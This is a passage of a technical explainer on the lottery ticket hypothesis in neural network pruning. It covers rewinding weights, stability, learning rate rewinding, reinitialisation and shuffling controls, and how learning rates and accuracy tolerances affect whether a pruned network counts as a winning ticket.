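The masked networks begin to match the full network's accuracy at almost the same restart steps at which they become stable. Masked ResNet-20 and VGG-16 also reach zero training error from these later restarts, but not from step 0. On these four networks, random masks and IMP masks with new weights remain unstable and fall short of the full network's accuracy at every restart step tested.

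Successful retraining is associated with the stability of the masked network, not the full network. *Model Merging* (2026), which covers combining trained networks by averaging their weights, gives the condition as stability of the full network. ResNet-50 is a counterexample, since its masked version matches the full network's accuracy when restored to weights from epoch 5 onward, but the full network is unstable until epoch 18. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* also found good restart points for three smaller residual networks before the full networks became stable.

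Stability and accuracy coincide for ResNet-20 at densities from 51.2% down to 13.4%, and for VGG-16 from 6.9% down to 1.5%. But networks with more weights left can match the full network's accuracy while still unstable, plausibly because a lightly pruned network can reach many good solutions, so it matters little which one noise leads it to.

### Three ranges of density

How much a pass says about the mask depends on how many weights the mask keeps. For ResNet-20 under the standard recipe, Frankle and colleagues found three ranges, counting a network as matching if it came within 0.2 percentage points of full accuracy:

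| Density of ResNet-20 | Random masks | IMP masks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | Match | Match |
| 80% to 13.4% | Fall short | Match, if the restart is late enough |
| Below 13.4% | Fall short | Fall short at every restart tried |

Experimenters can learn about IMP only in the middle range. Above it, the network has so many spare weights that it hardly matters which ones are pruned. Below it, there may be good masks that IMP cannot find, or there may be none.

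The boundaries differ a lot between networks. For VGG-16 they are 16.8% and 1.2%, so a mask with a density of 20% passes the test whether its weights are selected by IMP or at random. On ResNet-20, the same density would be a demanding test. Network size helps explain the difference. VGG-16 has 14.7 million weights and ResNet-20 has only 274,000, so even at 16.8% density, VGG-16 keeps about nine times as many weights as the whole of ResNet-20.

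Density also affects the choice of $k$. As IMP removes more weights, the first step at which the masked network is stable moves earlier, then levels off, then moves later. With random masks, that step keeps moving later until no restart makes the network stable.

### Why the first steps matter

*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measured the error barrier between the trained network from each round of IMP and the sparser one from the next round. For ResNet-20 with restarts at step 0 or step 250, barriers separated successive solutions and the sparse networks did not match the dense network's accuracy. With a restart at step 2,000, the barriers disappeared and the sparse networks matched it. At low densities, this link between barriers and accuracy held for both ResNet-20 and ResNet-50.

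This suggests why restoring the initial weights fails. The mask comes from a particular trained solution and allows training to reach a sparser solution in the same low-error region. The mask helps in the next round only if training returns to that region. Training from the weights at step 500 or 2,000 does so reliably. Training from step 0 can end in a different region because of noise, and since the mask was not chosen for that region, it is little better there than a random selection of weights.

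Like SGD noise, a small change to the weights can divert an untrained network. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made one small change to the weights of one of two identical copies of the full ResNet-20, then trained both on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier between the final networks. The same kind of change had far less effect when made 0.5% of the way into training, close to the 0.8% at which masked ResNet-20 had become stable in the 2020 experiments. The sensitivity therefore comes from the early state of the network, and removing all SGD noise would not eliminate it.

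Kwok and colleagues also found that stability kept increasing throughout training, and that a large enough disturbance halfway through could still create a barrier. The 2% criterion tests only whether a network can withstand disturbances as large as those SGD noise produces.

The training recipe changes when this happens. Larger batches and smaller learning rates counteract SGD noise, according to *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), which fits the success of ResNet-20 at step 0 when trained with a low learning rate. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, longer warmup and a wider, shallower network both helped, but even together they did not remove the barriers from the start of training.

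More training does not always make a network more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT language model on new tasks, starting from three different points in its original training, and the version from the latest point had the largest barriers on two of the tasks. Experimenters who move beyond small image classifiers therefore have to measure stability rather than assume that a later $k$ will provide it.

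### What the weights have learned by step k

A restart at $k > 0$ changes what the test can show, because the restored weights have already learned from the data. With batches of 128 images, ResNet-20 goes through the CIFAR-10 training set slightly more than once in 500 steps. Frankle and colleagues report that the full network's error is about 30% by then, so its accuracy has risen from the 10% of random guessing to about 70%, nearly three quarters of the way to its final level.

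By other measures, training has hardly started. Step 500 is less than 1% of the way through the schedule, and even at step 2,000, the surviving weights are about half as far from their initial values as from their final ones.

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, tested whether something simpler than ordinary training could produce equally good weights. To copy only the weights' general distribution, they shuffled the step-500 values among the connections within each layer. Accuracy dropped to the level of a restart at step 0, which shows that it matters which connection has which value.

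Training on randomly labelled images for up to ten epochs also gave no improvement over the initial weights, and longer training made things worse. Training without labels, for example by having the network predict how far a picture had been rotated, could approximate the effect of early training with correct labels, but it took about 32 times as long. The early steps thus seem to teach the network something about the images that it can also learn, more slowly, without labels.

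The network can reach good weights to restore without much data. In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, ResNet-20 needed 400 steps on the whole CIFAR-10 training set to reach them. Training for only 200 steps on a small set of the easiest images, those on which partly trained networks make the smallest errors, worked just as well. Training on the hardest images was little better than no early training. Randomising half of the labels cancelled the benefit, unless training again used only the easiest images, most of which still had correct labels.

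These results suggest that the first $k$ steps matter. When the weights are restored from step $k$ instead of from initialization, the sparse network only has to finish training that the full network began with all its connections. Passing the test is then also weaker evidence about the mask alone, because the restored weights have already had some training on the task.

*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* acknowledges that large networks may still contain winning tickets that IMP cannot find. But no better general method has made rewinding to an early epoch unnecessary, and in September 2026 *One Loop, Two Gains* still described it as the way to get reliable tickets from large networks.

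The best $k$ for the lottery ticket test is the earliest one that works. A later restart may be safer, but it leaves less of the learning to the sparse network. On ResNet-20, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos saw essentially no further gain in accuracy after step 2,000, so there is no reason to go beyond it.

### Rewinding only the learning rate

Someone who only wants a small, accurate network does not need to restore earlier weights. They can use Renda and colleagues' learning rate rewinding, which repeats only the earlier learning rates.

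Their ResNet-56 shows the difference from the other methods. Its original training lasted 182 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 91, then 0.01 until epoch 136, and 0.001 after that. Suppose the experimenter prunes it and retrains for 136 epochs:

| Method | Weights at the start of retraining | Learning rates during retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | From epoch 182 | 0.001 throughout |
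| Weight rewinding | From epoch 46 | 0.1 for 45 epochs, 0.01 for 45, 0.001 for 46 |
| Learning rate rewinding | From epoch 182 | 0.1 for 45 epochs, 0.01 for 45, 0.001 for 46 |

Retraining for all 182 epochs would repeat the whole schedule. *Reproducibility Study* (2021), which re-examines this work, describes this as weight rewinding with $k$ set to the end of training, followed by a complete new run.

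Renda and colleagues recommend the full-length version, with 20% of the remaining weights removed in each round. On ImageNet, it reduced ResNet-50 to 16.8% density with no loss of accuracy. Weight rewinding nearly matched these results on most networks, and both methods beat fine-tuning when retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time. For weight rewinding, this means restarting between 10% and 75% of the way through training, mostly far later than in lottery ticket experiments. Rewinding the weights to step 0 reduced accuracy after unstructured pruning, as it had in the 2019 experiments.

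Fine-tuning starts from the same final weights as learning rate rewinding, so the larger learning rates must account for the difference. Paul and colleagues' explanation, which applies to repeated pruning, is that each round needs new small weights to remove. Weight rewinding and learning rate rewinding both redistribute the weights enough to produce them, while fine-tuning at a low learning rate does not.

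Larger learning rates can also help a network recover from a bad start. *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding* (Gadhikar and Burkholz, 2024) links the success of learning rate rewinding to its ability to flip the signs of weights early in retraining. Gadhikar and Burkholz proved that it succeeds in more cases than IMP for a simplified network with one hidden unit. Their experiments suggest that it is also better at training many kinds of mask, including random ones.

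That is useful for compression, but it makes the method a poor test of masks. If learning rate rewinding can get good results from a random mask, its success with an IMP mask is weak evidence that IMP chose the right connections.

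## Retraining the mask from new random weights, with controls

An IMP mask that trains well from its original weights may still depend on them. Random reinitialisation, which keeps the mask and draws new starting weights, can show whether it does.

### The procedure

1. Make a mask with the density of interest and fix it. No weight enters or leaves it from now on.
2. Draw a new value for each surviving weight from the distribution $D$ that supplied the original ones.
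3. Train the masked network with the same recipe as before, including the optimiser, learning rates, batch size and number of steps.
4. Record its test accuracy and its speed. The usual measure of speed is the step at which the loss on held-out data is lowest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with several random draws. Then repeat everything with other masks, each from an IMP run that began with its own initial weights.
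6. Compare the averages with the full network and with the rewound mask (the same mask with its original weights).

The distribution $D$ often differs from layer to layer. In the 2019 version of their paper, Frankle and Carbin use Gaussian Glorot initialisation, which sets the variance of a layer's weights to $2/(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For Lenet, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. The new draw has to use the same standard deviation for each layer, or it will change the scale of the weights as well as their individual values.

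Rewinding weights to a later step $k$ makes the comparison harder because the rewound weights have already had $k$ steps of training, which gives them an advantage over a new random draw. Arora and Teuscher consider random reinitialisation meaningless in this case, and ran it only on a separate version of their search that prunes at step 0. An experimenter could also draw new weights for the full network and train it for $k$ steps before applying the mask, so that both networks get the same early training.

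Step 5 asks for several masks as well as several draws because accuracy varies with both. Suppose there are $M$ masks, with $R$ draws for each. If masks differ from one another with variance $\sigma_m^2$, and draws for the same mask with variance $\sigma_d^2$, the variance of the average accuracy is

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{MR}.$$

Extra draws reduce only the second term. A hundred draws on one mask would give a precise result for that mask, but would not show whether a mask from another IMP run would behave the same way.

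IMP needs one training run per round. Retraining the mask from three new random initialisations at every density adds three runs per round, so a complete set of reinitialisation results takes three times as much computation as finding the masks.

### What each control keeps and destroys

If accuracy falls with new weights, the starting weights matter. If it doesn't, the reason could be the exact positions of the surviving connections, the share of weights in each layer, or that the network has plenty of weights left. Further controls remove these properties one by one. All the networks in the table have the same total number of weights.

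| Network to train | Starting weights | Exact positions | Share of weights per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights and mask | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| New weights with the mask | Destroyed | Kept | Kept |
| Original weights with a shuffled mask | Drawn from $\theta_0$, but for other connections | Destroyed | Kept |
| Random pruning | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed (all layers have about the same density) |
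| Small dense network | Destroyed | Destroyed (no gaps) | Destroyed |

The shuffled mask in the table comes from layerwise shuffling, which moves the kept positions at random within each layer. In the earlier four-weight example, the initial weights were (0.2, −0.4, 0.1, −0.3) and the mask was (1, 0, 0, 1), so the rewound network started from (0.2, 0, 0, −0.3). If shuffling changed the mask to (0, 1, 1, 0), the network would start from (0, −0.4, 0.1, 0). The two nonzero values are original weights, but IMP had removed both.

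Because the shuffle ignores the initial values, the weights it selects at $k = 0$ are no better suited to their positions than a new random draw. The original weights with a shuffled mask therefore behave like new weights with a shuffled mask, and each property corresponds to a difference between two accuracies:

- The starting weights account for the difference between the original weights and new weights, both with the IMP mask.
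- The exact positions account for the difference between new weights with the IMP mask and the shuffled mask.
- The share of weights per layer accounts for the difference between the shuffled mask and random pruning.

The small dense network has as many weights as the pruned one, so if it trained just as well, there would be little reason to use a sparse network in practice. At a density of 3.6%, Lenet spreads about 9,600 weights over hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, while a dense network with that many weights would have hidden layers of only about 12 and 4 units.

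When the experimenter prunes every layer at the same rate, all layers have the same density, so layerwise shuffling and random pruning are effectively the same control. If the original weights come from a step $k > 0$, a shuffled mask selects partly trained weights, so the experimenter has to draw new weights as well as shuffle the mask.

Morcos, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *One ticket to win them all*, used this combined control as their standard comparison. They argue that keeping the IMP mask gives the supposedly random network information from the first training run, which makes it look better than a sparse network built without that run. This is a good reason to include the combined control, but not to drop reinitialisation with the mask intact, because if a rewound network beats one with new weights and a shuffled mask, either change could be responsible.

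Papers also use different names for the controls. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021) notes that "randomly shuffling" and "layerwise rearrange" both mean layerwise shuffling. "Layerwise weights shuffling", however, keeps the mask unchanged and shuffles the values of the surviving weights.

The word "pass" can be even more confusing because it can refer to opposite results. Arora and Teuscher say that a pruning method passes these checks when accuracy *falls* after shuffling or reinitialisation, because they want evidence that the method chose particular connections for particular weights. In the lottery ticket test, a mask fails if it loses accuracy with new weights, because the result doesn't show that the mask can be trained on its own.

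### A worked example

Suppose a full network reaches 92.0% accuracy, and repeated runs of the same kind differ by about 0.2 points. An experimenter uses IMP with global pruning to make masks with a density of 10%, rewinds to $k = 0$, and gets these invented averages:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original weights and mask | 91.9% |
| New weights with the mask | 89.6% |
| Original weights with a shuffled mask | 89.4% |
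| Random pruning | 88.1% |
| Small dense network | 86.9% |

The rewound network matches the full network's accuracy to within the variation between runs. Drawing new weights lowers accuracy by 2.3 points, so the sparse network needs its original weights to reach full accuracy. Shuffling the mask then lowers accuracy by only another 0.2 points, which could be chance, while evening out sparsity across the layers lowers it by 1.3. Without the original weights, the mask is therefore useful mainly as a guide to how many weights each layer should have.

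If the second accuracy were 91.8% instead of 89.6% and the others stayed the same, new weights would lower accuracy by 0.1 points, and shuffling the mask would lower it by 2.4. We would then conclude that the mask is a trainable architecture in its own right and that the exact positions of its connections matter.

The controls below the second row are needed for this verdict too. If random pruning had also reached 91.8%, the network would have had enough spare weights for almost any mask to work, and the good result with new weights would have shown nothing special about this one. (How close two accuracies must be to count as equal depends on the standard chosen for a pass.)

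### The 2019 results on Lenet

Frankle and Carbin made five masks at each density and drew new weights three times for each mask, so each average covers 15 runs for the reinitialised networks and five for the rewound ones.

On Lenet, average accuracy with new weights fell below the full network's at a density of 21.1%, or about 56,000 weights. With the original weights, this didn't happen until density reached 2.9%, or about 7,700 weights.

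Pruning also made the rewound networks learn faster, down to a density of 21%. The networks with new weights learned more and more slowly as they were pruned. At 21% density, the rewound network reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network and 2.51 times as fast as the network with the same mask and new weights. It was also half a percentage point more accurate than the network with new weights. These speeds imply that the network with new weights took about one and a half times as long as the full network to reach its lowest loss.

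The step of lowest validation loss is only a proxy for how fast a network learns, since it marks the point where the network begins to overfit. Frankle and Carbin checked it against the time the networks took to reach a given test accuracy, and the networks ranked in the same order.

The full Lenet misclassifies only about 2% of the digits, so half a point is about a quarter of its error. By the end of training, all the networks with a density of at least 5%, including those with new weights, classified every training image correctly. The original weights therefore helped Lenet mainly to learn sooner and to do better on new images.

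The mask also contributed, since Lenet's IMP masks with new weights did better than random masks of the same density. In later error-barrier experiments by Frankle and colleagues, at a density of 3.5%, the mask added 0.8 points and the original weights added another 0.7.

The position of the digits in MNIST images may explain the mask's contribution. The digits sit in the middle, so the pixels near the edge contain little information. Each weight in Lenet's first layer belongs to one pixel, so a mask can save weights by removing those for edge pixels. In the masks that Frankle and Carbin examined, some input pixels kept many connections while others kept few, which fits this explanation.

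### The 2019 results on Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6

The paper also reports results from the same experimental design on three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, named for their number of convolutional layers (two, four or six). A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so its weights are not tied to particular pixels.

Pruning and rewinding to the original weights helped these networks more than it helped Lenet. At the best density for each network, the rewound networks were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full network and reached their lowest validation loss 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast. With new random weights, the pruned networks took longer to train as pruning continued, and their accuracy began to fall at higher densities than with the original weights.

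With mild pruning, however, Conv-2 and Conv-4 kept their accuracy when given new random weights, and even improved. Frankle and Carbin suggest that the structure of the mask alone may help at moderate densities.

Random masks of the same density are a better comparison than the full network, which can't separate the effect of the remaining weights' positions from the effect of having fewer weights. Having fewer weights might reduce overfitting whichever ones remain. In an appendix to the paper, IMP masks with new weights did not differ significantly from random masks at the end of training on any of the convolutional networks. The improvement on Conv-2 and Conv-4 was measured earlier, at the step of lowest validation loss, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they leave little evidence that the exact positions helped.

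### Whether larger starting weights would be enough

Weights that start close to zero often stay there, and IMP removes them. The initial values of the surviving weights are therefore not typical draws from $D$. In most of Lenet's layers, they form two clusters, one on each side of zero. A new draw from $D$ puts many values back near zero, so reinitialisation also makes the starting weights smaller in magnitude on average, and that alone might explain why it hurts performance.

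Frankle and Carbin drew the new weights from the initial values of the surviving weights, separately for each layer. This kept each layer's distribution of initial values but assigned the values to connections at random. The resulting networks did little better than networks with ordinary new weights, with either plain SGD or the Adam optimiser. So on Lenet, it matters which connection gets which value.

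The starting weights do not have to match the original ones exactly. In another experiment, they kept the original weights and added random noise to each one. Noise with half the standard deviation of the layer's initial weights barely changed the accuracy. Even with noise at three times the standard deviation of the initial weights, the networks did better than with entirely new weights, although the noise was much larger than the original value for a typical weight. This much noise also makes the weights larger overall, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from what remained of the original values.

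### Controls on larger networks

Under their standard recipes, larger networks gain little or nothing from their original weights at $k = 0$, as the earlier results on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 showed. Recipes with a lower learning rate or a long warmup restore the advantage. Frankle and colleagues give these averages over three initialisations, all with standard deviations below 0.2 points for the sparse networks:

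| Network and recipe | Density | Full network | Original weights and mask | New weights with the mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, warmup | 8.6% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| VGG-16, low learning rate | 5.5% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| VGG-16, warmup | 1.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

Keeping the original weights adds 1.4 to 4.0 points. With new random weights, the IMP mask is at most 0.6 points better than a random mask. So these masks pass the test when they keep their original weights, but they are not good architectures on their own.

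The share of weights in each layer can matter a great deal, however. On CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues compared the IMP mask with versions shuffled within each layer or across the whole network, training each from new random weights with six random seeds. Shuffling within layers reduced accuracy somewhat. Shuffling across the network, which also changes the share of weights in each layer, reduced it much more.

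Their rewound networks beat all three, but this comparison is less clean because those networks started from weights that had already trained for one epoch, while the others started untrained. Comparisons among the three masks avoid this problem because all three started from new random weights.

Networks pruned in one shot also lose accuracy under the controls. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained networks fully, removed the smallest weights all at once, and trained again with the whole learning-rate schedule. The pruned ResNet-20 matched the full network with as few as 26.2% of its weights. With either a shuffled mask or new weights, it matched the full network only when it kept at least 51%.

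The unmodified networks in that experiment kept their final trained weights instead of being reset to $\theta_0$. Drawing new weights therefore removed everything the network had learned, along with any match between the mask and the initial values. The drop in performance from shuffling is more informative for the lottery ticket test, since it shows that magnitude pruning determined more than how many weights each layer kept.

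The more harmful control varied by network. When Frankle and colleagues pruned at different points in training, drawing new weights did more harm than shuffling on VGG-16 but less on ResNet-18. An experimenter who runs only one control could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which property matters.

### Three kinds of shuffling in Bayesian networks

In February 2026, Kuhn and colleagues applied a wider set of controls to ordinary and Bayesian image classifiers. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, and a small vision transformer called ViT-tiny. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to combine, using attention.

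In the Bayesian versions, each weight has a distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network samples a value from it whenever it uses the weight. During training, every batch of images passes through the network ten times with different samples. The pruning score is $|\mu|/\sigma$, so IMP removes the weights whose means are closest to zero relative to their standard deviations.

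All the networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs per round. Each round of IMP used global pruning to remove the usual 20% of the remaining weights, which left about 1.2% of the weights after twenty rounds.

For the controls, Kuhn and colleagues either drew new weights for the mask or kept the original weights and shuffled the mask in one of three ways:

| Shuffling | Where a kept position can move | Density of each layer afterwards |
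|---|---|---|
| Global | Anywhere in the network | Left to chance, but close to the overall density in large layers |
| Even | Anywhere in its layer, after every layer gets the same density | The overall density |
| Layerwise | Anywhere in its layer | The same as in the IMP mask |

Global shuffling can leave small layers with too few weights, and very small ones with none. Shuffling evenly across layers guarantees that every layer keeps some weights, but it also doesn't reproduce IMP's uneven pruning. The IMP masks kept more of the early layers and removed most of the weights from the deeper, larger ones, especially in the Bayesian networks.

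On ResNet-18 and VGG-11, global and even shuffling removed the IMP mask's whole advantage. Layerwise shuffling and new random weights both gave accuracy comparable to the rewound mask's, which was still the best. Most of the mask's benefit on these networks therefore came from the share of weights it kept in each layer. New weights did slightly better than layerwise shuffling, which suggests that the exact positions of the kept weights gave a smaller benefit.

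ViT-tiny behaved differently, with the largest accuracy gap between the rewound mask and the controls. All the controls lost accuracy together as the density fell. The network trained well only with both the IMP mask and the original weights. Keeping the mask without those weights, or keeping only the layer shares, did not help.

The evidence is stronger for the large gap than for the small ones. Kuhn and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. The error bars in their main pruning results come from repeated predictions by the same trained Bayesian network, so they don't measure how much the outcome would change with different starting weights. The slight advantage of new weights over layerwise shuffling could be chance. The Bayesian networks' new weights may also differ in distribution from the originals, since the paper describes drawing the original means from a uniform distribution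 and the new weights from a normal one.

Their proposed explanation for ViT-tiny is that convolutional networks have useful built-in assumptions about images, such as that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. A transformer has to learn these from the data, so it may depend more on favourable starting weights. Vision transformers also usually train on a much larger dataset before training on one as small as CIFAR-10. The gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of training ViT-tiny from random weights on so few images, and could shrink for a transformer that starts from pretrained weights.

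## Setting the training recipe and the standard for a pass

A mask can pass the lottery ticket test at one learning rate and fail at another, even when the network, images and pruning rule stay the same. The learning rate affects how accurate the full network becomes, which weights the mask keeps, and how well the masked network then trains.

### Learning rate and warmup in the 2019 experiments

Frankle and Carbin tested VGG-19 and ResNet-20 (which they called "Resnet-18") on CIFAR-10. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, iterative magnitude pruning found no winning tickets in either network, and the pruned networks did no better with their original initialization than with a new one. Lowering the learning rate helped, as did warmup, which increased the rate linearly from zero.

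| Network | Learning rate | Warmup | Result with original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.1 | None | No tickets |
| VGG-19 | 0.01 | None | Within 1 point of the full network down to 3.5% density |
| VGG-19 | 0.1 | 10,000 of 112,480 steps | Tickets down to 1.5% density |
| ResNet-20 | 0.1 | None, or any length tried | No tickets |
| ResNet-20 | 0.01 | None | Tickets, at best 89.5% accurate |
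| ResNet-20 | 0.03 | 20,000 of 30,000 steps | Tickets down to 11.8% density, at best 90.5% accurate |

Frankle and Carbin do not count the pruned VGG-19 networks trained at a learning rate of 0.01 as winning tickets, because they came close to the full network's accuracy without reaching it. The ResNet-20 tickets at 0.01 matched the full network trained at that rate, but the full network reached 90.5% at a rate of 0.1. Only warmup closed that gap, and it took up two thirds of the training schedule, with the learning rate still rising when its first cut was due.

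Small networks were less sensitive to the learning rate. In Frankle and Carbin's sweeps, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 produced winning tickets at every learning rate except the highest.

### Why a weak full network is easy to match

To save computation, Frankle and Carbin had shortened ResNet-20's training to about 78 epochs, by Ma and colleagues' count. Ma and colleagues compared that schedule with a standard one of 160 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.005:

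| Training length | Full network | IMP mask, original weights | IMP mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 78 epochs | 88.0% | 87.1% | 80.3% |
| 160 epochs | 89.6% | 87.4% | 82.9% |

The longer schedule raised the full network's accuracy by 1.6 points but raised that of the masked network with its original weights by only 0.3, so the gap between them grew from 0.9 points to 2.2. Ma and colleagues therefore count the masked network as a winning ticket by the 2019 standard on the shorter schedule but not on the longer one. When trained for 160 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached about 92.3%, roughly 5 points above the masked network on either schedule.

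To pass, the masked network has to match the full network's accuracy. If training is too short or too slow, the full network stops well below the accuracy it could reach, and a network with a tenth of the weights may have enough capacity to match it. If the full network stops at 88.0% when it could reach 92.3%, matching it is poor evidence that the masked network could also reach 92.3%.

A weak full network also makes the benefit of pruning look larger. In Frankle and Carbin's learning-rate sweep for Conv-2, the full network reached 67.6% accuracy at 0.0002, the rate used in their main experiments, and the best pruned network reached 70.9%, a gain of 3.3 points. At 0.0004, the full network reached 65.2% and the best pruned network 71.7%, a gain of 6.5 points. Most of the extra gain came from the full network's lower accuracy. In the extreme case, the full network fails to train, and almost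 any working mask would pass. With dropout and a rate of 0.0001, none of three full Conv-2 networks learned anything useful, but all three began to learn once pruning had reduced their density to about a quarter.

But the weak baseline is only part of the explanation, because the lower learning rate also produces a better sparse network. In another of Ma and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-20 at 91.4% sparsity reached 89.4% accuracy at a rate of 0.01, 0.9 points below the full network's 90.3%. At a rate of 0.1, it reached 87.3%, 5.1 points below the full network's 92.4%. Raising the rate improved the full network by 2.1 points and made the sparse one worse by the same amount.

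### Five conditions and two grades of ticket

Ma and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, in which the full network has to be *well-trained*, with a suitable learning rate and enough epochs. A winning ticket then has to meet five conditions:

1. The mask removes a non-trivial share of the weights, and the masked network trains for enough epochs. Ma and colleagues put the useful minimum at about 60% sparsity, where unstructured pruning starts to speed up real devices.
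2. A small dense network with the same number of weights is clearly less accurate.
3. At some learning rate, the mask with its original weights is clearly more accurate than the same mask with new weights at any learning rate.
4. At some learning rate, it is about as accurate as the full network trained at that same rate.
5. At some learning rate, it is about as accurate as the well-trained full network.

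"About as accurate" means falling short by at most 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1 point on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (harder datasets with 100 and 200 classes), and 1.5 points on ImageNet. The advantage over new weights must exceed 0.5 points.

A *jackpot* ticket meets all five conditions. A *secondary prize* ticket meets the first four but falls short of the well-trained network. By this standard, the ResNet-20 tickets of 2019 are at most secondary prizes.

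Ma and colleagues tested 14 combinations of network and dataset, running each experiment three times at a range of learning rates:

| Dataset | Networks | Jackpot | Secondary prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20, ResNet-32, ResNet-18, MobileNet-v1, VGG-16 | None clear; MobileNet-v1 borderline | ResNet-20, ResNet-32, ResNet-18, MobileNet-v1 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same five | None clear; ResNet-18 borderline | Including ResNet-32 and ResNet-18 |
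| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | None | None |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | None | None |

The result for VGG-16 is unclear because the paper's summary of results lists no ticket of either grade for it, while the text reports secondary prizes at sparsities of 94.5% or higher.

They attribute the scarcity of jackpots to network size. ResNet-20 has so few weights that removing most of them always lowers accuracy. VGG-16 is large enough that, after pruning, it trains about as well from new initial weights as from the original ones. Networks between these extremes came closest to producing jackpots.

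Results from before 2021 suggest that jackpots may exist at higher sparsity. With warmup, Frankle and Carbin's VGG-19 at 98.5% sparsity matched the full network, which was itself about a point better than the full network trained without warmup. New weights did much worse. This seems to meet every condition except the comparison with a small dense network, which remains open. In the 2020 error-barrier experiments, VGG-16 with warmup at the same sparsity fell half a point short of the best full network. The sparsities that Ma and colleagues list for VGG-16 go up only to 95.6%, which leaves about three times as many weights as 98.5% does.

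The requirement to beat new weights also excludes masks that train well from any weights. At 91.4% sparsity, VGG-16's pruned network was about as accurate as the full network, but Ma and colleagues record no ticket because new weights came within half a point of the original ones. Yet a mask that trains well from any weights is more useful than one that needs a particular set, and it comes closer to being a trainable architecture in its own right. The requirement makes sense only for the narrower claim that the original weights help make the network trainable.

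### Overlap between initial and trained weights

Why do the original weights help at low learning rates and not at high ones? Ma and colleagues looked for an answer in which weights are large before and after training. For each layer $l$, let $T_p(\theta^l)$ be the positions of the fraction $p$ of its weights with the largest absolute values. The overlap between two sets of weights is

$$R_p(\theta, \theta') = \frac{\sum_l \left| T_p(\theta^l) \cap T_p(\theta'^l) \right|}{p \sum_l N_l},$$

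where $N_l$ is the number of weights in layer $l$, counting only the survivors if the network is pruned. If the two rankings have nothing to do with each other, a position in one top group has a chance $p$ of being in the other, so $R_p$ is close to $p$. A higher value means that weights which are large in one set tend to be large in the other.

In the ten-weight layer used earlier to illustrate IMP, for example, eight weights survived the first round. With $p = 0.5$, the four largest at the start were weights 1, 4, 7 and 8, and the four largest after training were 1, 4, 5 and 8. Three of the four are the same, so the overlap is 0.75, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

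Ma and colleagues used $p = 0.1$ on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at 83.2% sparsity. At low learning rates, the trained weights overlapped with the original weights well above chance, but not with new random weights. At high rates the original weights lost this advantage, and the masked network reached the same accuracy from either set of starting weights.

A low learning rate may move the weights too slowly to change their ranking by size. Magnitude pruning would then keep many weights that were already large at the start, so the mask would suit the original weights. A high rate would change the ranking much more, leaving the mask with little connection to $\theta_0$. Ma and colleagues regard strong overlap between the largest weights before and after training as a sign of poor training, because it goes with a less accurate full network.

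The measure can't be the full explanation, though. Zhou and colleagues found that keeping the weights with the largest initial values gave no reliable gain over random pruning, so a large initial value is not enough. Frankle and Carbin also found that the weights in winning tickets move further during training than other weights. Both findings are compatible with high overlap if large weights mostly grow. But they rule out the idea that a ticket works because its weights are almost trained already.

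### How large a shortfall to allow

Ma and colleagues' tolerances follow common practice in pruning research rather than any theory. Frankle and colleagues had used a tolerance of 0.2 points for ResNet-20. *One Loop, Two Gains* leaves the tolerance as a free parameter $\epsilon$ and defines the winning ticket as the sparsest candidate within it, so a larger $\epsilon$ yields a smaller ticket.

Variation between training runs gives some basis for a choice. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) lists six runs of a ResNet under each of three warmup schedules, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points. The six runs without warmup ranged from 85.32% to 85.85%, a spread of just over half a point among networks trained in the same way. With one run of each network, then, a difference of 0.5 points could easily be chance. With averages of three runs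 each, the standard deviation of the difference falls to

$$0.2 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.16 \text{ points},$$

and half a point is about three times that. So 0.5 is a sensible threshold for three runs, and 0.2 would need more. The tolerance still doesn't establish equality, because a ticket with a true shortfall of 0.3 points would pass about nine times in ten.

The same shortfall in points is also a larger relative increase in errors when a network makes fewer errors to begin with. ResNet-20 at 92.4% misclassifies 760 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so a shortfall of 0.5 points adds about 7% to its errors. For a ResNet-50 that gets 76.1% on ImageNet, a shortfall of 1.5 points adds about 6%, so the two tolerances are about equally strict. Half a point would be much more lenient on handwritten digits, because Lenet makes so few errors on them.

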